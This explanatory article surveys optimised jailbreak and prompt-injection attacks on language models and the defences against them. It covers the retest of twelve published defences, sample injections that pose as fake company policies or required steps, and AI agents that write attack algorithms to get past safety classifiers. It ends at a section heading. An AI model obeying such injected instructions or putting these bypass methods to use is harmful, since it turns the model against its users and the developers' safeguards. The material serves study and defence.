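# Defending deployed AI models against optimised adversarial attacks

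## Optimised attacks and the main kinds of defence

An optimised attack on an AI model is an input found by automated search. The search tries many candidates, scores each one and improves the best until the model does what the attacker wants. The usual targets today are large language models, which produce text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Companies sell access to them as chatbots and as agents, which use tools to do things such as send email or edit files. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests and to give some people's instructions priority over others'. Users have looked for ways round that training since the first chatbots appeared, much of the time by hand. A search program can do this on a much larger scale, so how long a defence holds depends partly on how much search an attacker can run.

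### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that lets a user get a model to do what its developer meant it to refuse. Suppose a company trains a homework tutor to give hints but withhold finished answers. A pupil could jailbreak it by asking for a scene from a play in which a teacher reads the answers aloud. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. For the tutor, that would be a phrasing that gets finished answers in every subject on the syllabus, which one pupil could find and share with the class.

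In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page, to turn the model against the user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. David C explains that this can work because a language model receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts the next token from all of it. Databases once had a similar flaw, SQL injection, which engineers fixed with queries that keep data and commands apart. David C thinks there may never be an equivalent fix for prompt injection.

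People often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, as the software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained, and the companies' own terms add to the confusion. OpenAI uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions, which is close to a jailbreak, and "indirect" for instructions in material that reaches the model through a tool. Its models resist direct attacks much better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* put the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 at about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. Cross's (2026) *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* reported that its successor, GPT-6 Sol, had a robustness of 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones.

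An attack success rate can mean the share of attempts that work, as in OpenAI's figures, or the share of target tasks on which at least one attempt works. The second is usually higher, sometimes many times higher, so a rate means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

### The search loop and what the attacker can see

Most optimised attacks repeat the four steps described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The attack proposes some candidate inputs, scores how close each comes to the attacker's goal, selects the most promising and updates how it proposes the next batch. Attacks differ mainly in who or what proposes the candidates. In a reinforcement-learning attack, a second language model proposes them and is trained with rewards for candidates that score well. In a genetic search, a language model alters the best candidates so far. People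 who attack models by hand follow much the same steps, and at the time of that paper expert humans still routinely beat the automated methods.

Attackers can also use gradients, which show how the score would change if each part of the input changed slightly, so the search can move in the direction that helps. This works very well on images but less well on text, because one word can't be changed gradually into another. Nasr and colleagues call such attacks on language models still unreliable. They can also be slow. One well-known method from 2023 takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to tune a string of only twenty tokens.

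How an attacker gets the score depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model has, the attacker can see the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see responses. Some black-box systems return a numerical confidence with each answer, while others return only the answer. Confidence numbers help a search a great deal because the attacker can tell which failed attempts came closer, so some defences blur them. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) showed that even the best existing add-on defence of this type failed once attackers adapted to it, and then proposed a replacement.

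An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence it faces. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner add that the attacker builds it after the defender has completely specified the defence. An attack can be optimised, adaptive or both. Running a generic search program unchanged against a new defence is an optimised attack but not an adaptive one, while a person who reads how a filter works and writes one message to get past it has made an adaptive attack without any search.

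Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the defence, a convention that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Designs leak, and an attacker can often infer them from a system's responses. Nasr and colleagues add that a test should measure the strength of the defence rather than the attacker's ignorance. They also grant the attacker plenty of computing power, and would not call a defence secure in the cryptographer's sense if a cluster of processors could overcome it in 24 hours. They say they are not studying how hard any given defence is to break, although a company would want to know this when deciding what a defence is worth.

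### Repeated attempts

Suppose each try succeeds 0.1% of the time. If the tries are independent, all of 1,000 tries fail with probability 0.999^1000, about 37%, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

At a success rate of 0.1% per try, the attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once by the 693rd try. A defence that lowers the rate to 0.01% cuts the chance of a success within 1,000 tries from 63% to about 10%, but over 10,000 tries the chance is 63% again. The attacker needs ten times as many tries against the better defence, so if the price of a try falls tenfold, the total cost of the attack is the same as before.

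Real tries are not independent, and developers now publish enough figures to show how far real results differ from the formula's predictions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported how that older Anthropic model did on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gave figures for its successor, Opus 4.6, and Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quoted results for newer models. The fifth column below shows the formula's prediction based on the single-try rate.

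| Model | One try | Number of tries | At least one success | If tries were independent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% | Schneier |
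| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% | Schneier |

The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. In every row, repetition helped the attacker less than the formula predicts, probably because a single-try success rate averages over easy and hard targets. Attacks on easy targets succeed early, and on a hard target the hundredth try may be hardly more likely to succeed than the first. The setting also matters, since all 200 attempts against the same Opus 4.6 model failed in a constrained coding environment.

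Search has the opposite effect, because the attacker learns from failures. If, for illustration, this learning doubled the 0.1% attacker's success rate after every hundred tries, the chance of at least one success in 500 tries would be about 96%, against 39% for an attacker who learns nothing. A single-try rate measured with a fixed set of attacks doesn't show how fast search would raise the success rate.

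Attacks may still succeed against a model that resisted every attack in testing. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. By a statistical rule of thumb, if none of n independent trials succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/n, which here is 2.3%. For an assistant that had survived 6,000 attempts, the same rule gives 0.05%, but only for attackers like the ones who had already tried. Willison (2026) said of that case that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through.

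### The kinds of defence

The easiest defence to add is an instruction in the prompt. The developer reminds the model what to refuse, or puts tags around untrusted material and tells the model to treat it as data. David C lists such marking among the things that make injection harder. It cannot make injection impossible, because the added text is in the same stream as the untrusted material.

Adversarial training changes the model itself. The developer collects or generates attacks and trains the model to resist them. How well this works depends heavily on whether the attacks are a fixed collection or come from a search that continues against the model as it improves. Researchers write the second approach as a min–max formula.

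A safety classifier is a separate model, or a small detector reading the main model's internal state, that flags or blocks dangerous exchanges. It can check inputs, outputs or both, and the developer can replace it without retraining the main model. David C considers a filter that blocks known bad phrases a poor substitute, because an attacker can keep rephrasing. A classifier's drawback is that it blocks some harmless requests, and a stricter setting produces more of these false positives.

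Other defences can also make models refuse harmless requests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects without a standing prompt and 1.54% on the company's public chat service, which adds one. The later Claude Fable 5.1 refused 0% and 0.34%, respectively.

Monitoring means recording what a system does and looking for signs of attack. David C points out that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal it early. Batch-level monitoring looks for patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone. It should help detect optimised attacks, because a search may send thousands of similar failed requests before one succeeds. An attacker who can practise on a private copy of the model avoids sending those failures to the deployed system.

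Developers limit what an agent may do because they assume that some attack will work. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties within one session, unless a human or some other reliable check supervises it. The properties are processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside world. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message containing hidden instructions to forward the user's private mail to the attacker. The theft fails if the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, has no access to private mail, or can't send anything to a stranger until the user approves the draft.

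Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called the rule the best practical advice while nobody has a reliable way to block prompt injections. A limit of this kind does not rely on the model noticing an attack, so a better search for attacks does not weaken it. However, it makes the system less convenient to use, and Meta concedes that people may approve a warning without reading it.

### What image classifiers taught

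Researchers had already tried several of these ideas on image classifiers, models that assign a picture to a category. From about 2014 they studied adversarial examples, which are pictures altered very slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. Typically, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, too little for most people to notice. Gradient search found adversarial examples with little computation and far more reliably than any human could.

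Researchers proposed many defences, but most did not last. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect", which they attributed largely to the difficulty of testing. Researchers had tested their defences against old, fixed attacks. But Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

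Adaptive testing did not help as much as one might expect. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had come with adaptive tests, and circumvented every one with published techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. One defence kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. This made the output jump so much that gradients became useless to an attacker, but the adversarial examples still existed. In some such cases, a black-box search over the model's scores worked where gradients did not.

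Several rules for testing came out of these years. The tester should attack the whole defence, or its weakest essential part, and should check that a higher score in the search means a stronger attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* adds that the tester should count the worst attack for each picture. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on half the pictures and a second attack fools it on the other half. Accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but zero against an attacker who can use both. Write f(a(x)) = 1 if the classifier still labels picture x correctly under attack a, and 0 if not. The accuracy to report is the mean over x of the minimum over a of f(a(x)), not the minimum over a of the mean over x.

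Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each attack must be carefully tuned to the defence it targets. Yao, Bielik and colleagues soon weakened that conclusion in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, which treats such attacks as combinations of reusable parts that a program can search through.

The cycle continued after 2020. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that a newer image defence, which had raised cautious hopes, was only very slightly robust. Rando, Zhang and colleagues write in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that the small-change problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, and they expect language models to be harder still. An attacker can send a language model any text, with no equivalent of the limit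 on pixel changes, and judging whether an answer is harmful is much harder than comparing two labels. When Nasr and colleagues retested twelve language-model defences in 2025, they found that researchers had gone back to testing against fixed lists of old attacks.

Rando and colleagues also record a more hopeful view, that jailbreaks may be a simpler problem than attacks on image classifiers in one respect. An image classifier has to be able to give every label, such as "cat", when the picture calls for it. A developer who wants to prevent one kind of chatbot behaviour can prevent it in every context, and a chatbot that refused everything about nerve agents would lose few users.

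## Twelve published defences retested by attackers who adapt

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, published tests of twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The papers that introduced these defences had mostly reported attack success rates close to zero. When attackers adapted to each defence, most of the rates rose above 90%, and the lowest headline figure was 71%. The study later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer security conference.

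### The attackers and the tests

The researchers had four kinds of attacker and tested each defence with the ones they thought most likely to beat it. They used the gradient attack on only one defence. The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model without safety training that first read the methods section of the defence's paper. It made five attempts per session and received the system's reply and a score after each one. The search attacker used genetic search with at most 800 queries per task, and a separate language model graded its attempts from 1 to 10.

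More than 500 people also attacked some of the same systems in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but the organisers did not tell them which defences were in use.

Nasr and colleagues tested jailbreak defences on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They tested most of the prompt-injection defences on AgentDojo, a simulated office where an agent handles email, calendars, files, chat messages and travel bookings. Each AgentDojo test pairs something the user wants, such as a list of the people invited to an event, with something the attacker wants, such as an email to a stranger. The software checks whether the email went out, so nobody has to interpret the agent's words. They used 80 of these pairs. For the other defences, they followed the tests in the original papers.

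AgentDojo comes with fixed attack templates, and the creators of several defences had tested against them. The static rates below are the share of pairs on which one stock template works, while the search rates are the share on which at least one of up to 800 queries works. Some of the increase from static to search rates must therefore come from making more attempts rather than from adapting.

### Instructions in the prompt

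Spotlighting uses special markers to show the model which text to trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so the model does not lose track of the request. Both rest on the idea that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's task. Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these defences, while their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

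The 1% figure comes from using Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model its developers had already trained to resist injections. But on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stock template worked on 28% of the tasks with Spotlighting and 30% with no defence, so Spotlighting did little there even before anyone adapted to it.

One common type of successful injection presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user asked. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the false step looks like part of carrying out the request.

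The third prompting defence, RPO, is meant to stop jailbreaks. Its creators used gradients to find the wording of a standing prompt that best blocked a collection of earlier and machine-generated attacks. On HarmBench, the reinforcement-learning attacker had a 98% success rate against RPO, and the gradient attacker had 96%. Across all three prompting defences, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the defence and without it.

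### Training on a fixed set of attacks

Three of the defences change the model itself. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce a harmful answer. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded against it 100% of the time on HarmBench.

StruQ and MetaSecAlign defend against prompt injection. StruQ puts the user's request and outside material into separate types of message and trains the model to follow instructions only in the first type. Chawin Sitawarin, who helped create StruQ, also co-wrote the retest. The attacker had to make the model print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task, and succeeded in every case, usually with text that imitated the developer's instructions.

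For MetaSecAlign, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, kept StruQ's separation and trained the model on pairs of answers. In one of their examples the user asks for a recipe, and the outside material names a dish, omelette, and then asks about the origins of yoga. The model should learn to prefer the recipe to the answer about yoga. Let x be the input with the injection in it, w the wanted answer and l the unwanted one. Training minimises

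−log σ( β log [π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)] − β log [π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)] ).

Here π(w|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer w to input x, and π₀(w|x) is the same probability for the original, undefended model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely training keeps the model to the original. The loss falls as the wanted answer becomes more likely, and the unwanted answer less likely, than in the original model.

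This training brought the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks down to about 2%. The search attack reached 96%.

A model can do well on a narrow set of training attacks by learning something simpler than the rule its developers intended. The training data for SecAlign, MetaSecAlign's predecessor, always put the injection at the end of the outside material, and the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo the last instruction is often the user's own request, and the large SecAlign model completed only 6.2% of user tasks, against 59.8% for the undefended model. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues fixed this by putting about half of the injections at the beginning, and usefulness recovered. But the training attacks still took only a few simple forms and didn't show the model what an attacker would try next. Image researchers had found the same weakness in training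 on attacks prepared in advance, and got meaningful robustness only when they generated new attacks against the model throughout training.

A later revision of the MetaSecAlign paper cites Nasr and colleagues and says that MetaSecAlign "cannot resist strong adaptive attacks". The first paper on the method, *SecAlign* (2024), had already said that it was not a standalone solution.

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same people, identifies a second fault, in the formula. π₀(w|x) and π₀(l|x) describe how the undefended model answers an input containing an injection, and that model often obeys the injection. The training therefore holds the new model close to the behaviour it is supposed to remove. SecPO instead gives the undefended model the clean input and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. It also trains on attacks that a search program keeps generating against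 the model. Within 800 attempts, the same search attack succeeded on 8.8% of AgentDojo tasks against the resulting 27-billion-parameter model, compared with 78.8% against MetaSecAlign. The new formula accounted for a 2.4- to 4.6-fold reduction in attack success, depending on the attack. Like the original results for the twelve defences, these come from the creators' own tests, but these tests used adaptive attacks.

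### Detectors and ordinary office messages

Four of the twelve defences are detectors, safety classifiers that look for signs of an attack. Three (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard) are small models trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Model Armor, is a Google product whose design is not public. The search attacker had access to each detector's verdict and confidence score. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model, the attacker succeeded on 90% of the tasks against Protect AI, 94% against PromptGuard, 90% against Model Armor and 71% against PIGuard.

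Many of the injections that got through read like everyday business messages. One cited a new company policy requiring anyone who moved a meeting to also delete a temporary file. A detector given only the message can't determine whether the policy exists or whether the user would want the file deleted. Offices send many legitimate messages like this, so a detector strict enough to block the false one would block many of them too.

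Two of the detectors were already too strict to be practical. The agent completed 74% of user tasks with no defence but only 39% with either Protect AI's detector or PIGuard. It completed 72% with PromptGuard, but that detector stopped few attacks. The stock template still worked on 26% of the tasks, compared with 30% with no defence. PIGuard achieved its relatively good result while preventing almost half of the agent's useful work, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that the result would hold if PIGuard were adjusted to an acceptable rate of false positives.

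Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had found the same failure in detectors some months earlier, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They attacked eight defences, including three detectors, on agents that ran on two small open models. Their gradient attacks had full access to the weights of both the agent and the defence, and succeeded against every defence in more than half of 100 test cases. A Protect AI detector flagged 61% of the original injections, but only 1% on one agent and 10% on the other once the attackers optimised against the detector as well as the agent.

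Another of the eight defences flagged text with high perplexity, which a language model rates as improbable, because gradient attacks tend to produce gibberish. It caught 65% of ordinary gradient attacks but 1% of those the researchers had tuned to read more naturally. The test was hard for the defender because the models were weak and the attacker could see everything, and Zhan and colleagues did not test the defences in combination.

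Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a limited part of a larger defence. Detectors are easy to add, and they stop some unskilled attackers, who only send known attacks.

### Secret tests of the input

The last two defences rely on a secret the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the outside material. If the model fails to repeat the word, the material has probably taken control of it, and the system rejects the material. The Data Sentinel paper reports that this model, trained with simulated adaptive attacks in mind, missed almost no attacks.

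In the retest, the attacker had to turn a request to judge the sentiment of a text into a request to label spam, or the reverse, without being detected. It got past the defence in every case, and the main model then did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The successful attacks redefined the user's task but left the form of the answer unchanged. The reinforcement-learning attacker failed almost completely at first, but midway through training it found a handful of partial successes and quickly refined them. A tester with a smaller budget might have stopped before then and concluded that the defence worked.

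MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an injection, since the user's request was missing from the second run. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded on 76% of the tasks even when the attacker didn't know about MELON, because some injections happened to work only in the normal run. When the attacker knew the design, it soon wrote injections that applied only to the user's real task, and the success rate rose to 95%.

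### Comparing defences on the same test

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the twelve defences by success rate, because the benchmarks and attackers differ. Seven of the defences, however, were tested with the same search, AgentDojo tasks and models. The first three columns of figures below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | User tasks completed | Stock attack works | Search works | Search works on GPT-5 Mini |
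|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The stock attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, but the search succeeded on 75% of the tasks. A developer who had run only the stock attack would have missed this vulnerability.

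The results on GPT-5 Mini are also the best evidence that some of the defences help. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness, but on this model Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, a drop of about 22 of the 80 tasks, without making the agent less useful. The search ran only once per task and its results varied a lot from run to run, so gaps of a few points mean little, but this gap is probably too large to be chance alone. The researchers expect that running several searches in parallel would also raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

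Combining defences did not help much. MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B, so comparing the two models behind each detector shows what the retraining adds. With PIGuard as the detector, the search attack succeeded on 61% of tasks against ordinary Llama and 64% against MetaSecAlign.

The study left out agents that settle on a plan before they read any untrusted text, because injections could not have succeeded against them in most of its scenarios. Those agents can do fewer kinds of task. Other designs also avoid leaving the decision to the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an adaptive attacker, which made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that held used ordinary program code to check the model's output,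 and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Secrets are easier to check for than most harmful outputs, because the developer knows exactly which text must not appear, while most harmful outputs have no fixed wording.

### Human attackers and automated graders

The contest and the search had 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario while the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. So the automated attacks of 2025 were already about as good as a committed individual, but a large group of people could still break a defence that withstood them.

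In the contest, 44% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with Spotlighting in place, compared with 29% on the same task without it. This may be because participants applied what they had learned on one challenge to the next. MELON lowered the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode from 11.1% to 0.4%, but participants still got past it 69 times across all the models.

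Attackers that learn from a score can also learn to exploit the scoring. The reinforcement-learning attacker used against StruQ raised its score by repeating a phrase many times. Language models tend to echo repeated text, so the higher score gave the researchers no information about the defence. They checked all their successful attacks by hand for such tricks. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found that only 29% of the attacks on GPT-5 that a grading model marked as successful had actually succeeded.

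Rando and colleagues describe other ways graders give misleading results. Many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack that fools the main model may also fool the grader, which then records the attack as a failure. A defence could also use the same grader to block whatever it labels unsafe, and would then automatically get a perfect score.

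Better graders would solve only part of the problem. Rando and colleagues add that it is often unclear what should count as an attack. For example, a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful text gets harmful output but learns nothing new. Without a limit on what attackers may send, researchers have no firm basis for proving that a defence works, so they build defences by trial and error. Companies also change their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce, and no single number measures whether a general-purpose model is still useful. Rando and colleagues advise researchers either to demonstrate a real danger or to study a narrow, precisely defined problem. AgentDojo partly follows the second approach, since its software can check whether the email was sent.

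Nasr and colleagues similarly conclude that a test can't prove a defence robust, however strong the attack that fails to break it. They urge researchers to spend time attacking their own defences by hand and to make them easy for others to attack. They also want AI companies to give their human testers the details of any defence in use.

### How much of this a real attacker could do

Attackers in the study had ample computing power, but most successful attacks used little of it, which limits how much the results might overstate the risk from everyday attackers. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard, the highest of the seven. No combination of model and defence had a median above 110.

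A better reason for caution is that the attackers knew the user's task and watched the agent's responses. Somebody who emails a stranger's assistant usually sees neither, and would have to practise on a copy of the system or on a different model. Hofer and colleagues tested practising on a different model by tuning gradient attacks on a small open model and sending them to larger ones from other companies. Fewer than 2% of attempts worked on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their modest black-box search directly against GPT-5 succeeded in about 5% of attempts, but over four runs it succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs.

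The gap between static and adaptive attacks is also smaller in some other tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the strongest attack of each kind on a range of defences for a small open model. Static attacks had an average success rate of 21.7%, and adaptive attacks 41.8%.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, comes closer than any of the results above to separating the effect of learning from that of repetition. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked one another in 21 scenarios, with up to 15 rounds per battle. The attacker kept a record of earlier rounds, while the defender started afresh each time. In the first round, attacks succeeded in 0% of battles against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. By round 15, the success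 rates had reached 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and were still rising.

Across all three defenders, the attackers' success rate was about 0.3% in one round and 11.4% in fifteen. Fifteen independent tries at 0.3% would give less than 5%, so the attackers seem to have gained from learning, although the first-round rate is based on only about three successes. In a separate, more direct test on three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers without that record won none of 36 with the same number of attempts.

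The benchmark probably exaggerates the difference between one round and fifteen, because Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios partly so that attacks would emerge over several rounds. This is less of a problem for the experiment with the attackers' memory, since both groups had the same scenarios and number of tries. In another experiment, giving the defender a memory of the earlier rounds cut the attackers' success rate from 57% to 31%. That defence requires a continuing conversation, so it is unavailable when each injection reaches a new session.

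An instruction in the prompt also did better in Jain and colleagues' tests than in most of the results from Nasr and colleagues. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to prefer the original task when later text contradicted it. Across six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 26% of battles. In two scenarios that relied on false claims of authority, successful attacks fell from 23 of 90 to none. In a third scenario, where the attacker wanted a password, the paragraph made no difference.

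Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks. The replays worked 67% of the time against the model the attacker had practised on and 12% of the time against the other models. An attacker who can practise on the real system therefore has a large advantage, and a company that sells access to its model lets anyone with an account practise on it.

### The test repeated on newer models

Models have become much harder to attack since 2025. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) is by a Google DeepMind team, three of whom co-wrote the earlier study. It reports that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Attacks saved from a public human contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models.

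Other researchers struggle to get a strong adaptive attacker, because the teams that build one seldom release it for fear of misuse. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on a newer defence, claims robustness only to static attacks. It also reports tests with a public adaptive attack, but in most set-ups the attack never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. The paper states that these failed runs are not evidence of robustness.

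Kurakin and colleagues built a stronger attacker from sixteen AI agents that shared notes and their best attempts, with at most 320 tries per scenario. The attacker's goal was a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood-pressure reading during a tutoring appointment. This tests whether a model obeys the attacker's instructions, but a model that does might still refuse a harmful action. The team switched off the defences outside the model. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest of the seven models tested, the agents succeeded in 13% of 100 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34% within 320.

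With Google's added defences switched on, a version of the attack succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries, although the target was an older, weaker model, Gemini 3.6 Flash.

The result against Argon depended on which model did the attacking. The 13% and 34% figures are for agents that ran on Argon itself. Agents that ran on any of three older Gemini models succeeded in none of the 100 scenarios within 150 tries, so a developer who tested Argon only with those attackers would have found no successful attacks.

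## AI agents that write new attack algorithms

People designed the search methods in the tests described so far. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent design them instead. The agent's methods beat more than 30 published ones, both at getting past a safety classifier and at prompt injection. The researchers first published the study in March 2026 and have since revised it with newer agents and tougher comparisons.

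### How the agent worked

The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model write and run programs. It started with code for the published methods and a record of how well each had performed. In each round it read the results so far, proposed a new method or a change to an old one, wrote the program, ran it and checked the score. It then began the next round without waiting for anyone.

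Each method searches for a short string of tokens that makes a model produce a chosen text when the string is added to the input. Let x be the input with the string in it, and t₁, t₂, … the tokens of the chosen text. The score, called the loss, is

L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after everything that comes before it. A lower loss means that the model is more likely to produce the chosen text. This kind of score suits an agent well, because it shows which of two failed programs came closer. The researchers fixed the length of the string and the amount of computation, so a method couldn't win just by running for longer.

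The agent developed its methods on a few practice texts. The researchers then scored these methods on unseen texts and, in some tests, on unseen models.

### What the new methods achieved

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safety classifier from OpenAI that reasons about whether a message breaks a developer's written policy. The agent practised on a single harmful request. On 40 unseen requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, its best method got past the classifier 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. An attacker would still need to jailbreak the main model behind the classifier.

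For the second test, the agent practised making three small models produce random tokens, so that it couldn't exploit the meaning of any particular text. The researchers then used its methods for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained to ignore instructions in outside material. The attack had to make the model print one fixed word. The best agent-written methods succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best earlier method succeeded on 82%, even after tuning.

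Nasr and colleagues had already broken this defence, so its failure was no surprise. The new finding is that an agent that had never practised on the defence wrote a method that could break it. The method carried over, but the program still ran a new search for each test, with full access to Meta-SecAlign's weights.

Most of the agent's versions only changed the settings of an earlier version, so the researchers tested whether ordinary tuning would have done as well. They ran Optuna, a standard program that searches for good settings, for 100 trials on each of 25 published methods, whereas the agent had 100 experiments in total. They also repeated the test with other agents. The table shows the loss on one small model, Qwen-2.5-7B.

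| Source of the method | Loss on practice texts | Loss on unseen texts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Published method, tuned by Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Same published method, untuned | 3.78 | 4.02 |

Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, did as well as Opus 4.6. The two agents independently arrived at the same algorithm with different settings. GLM-5.1 did worse than ordinary tuning, so using an agent doesn't guarantee a strong attack.

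On another model, Llama-2-7B, several older methods beat the agent's best ones, even though the agent had practised on that model. The agent's lead over earlier methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B shrank from 44 percentage points in the March version of the study to 18 in the revision, because the best earlier method's success rate rose from 56% to 82%. Panfilov and colleagues themselves warn that comparing a new attack with untuned old ones can make it look more original than it is.

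The agents did worse when they started with only GCG, a well-known method from 2023, instead of the full library. So part of their success came from previously published research.

### Should every defence have to survive this?

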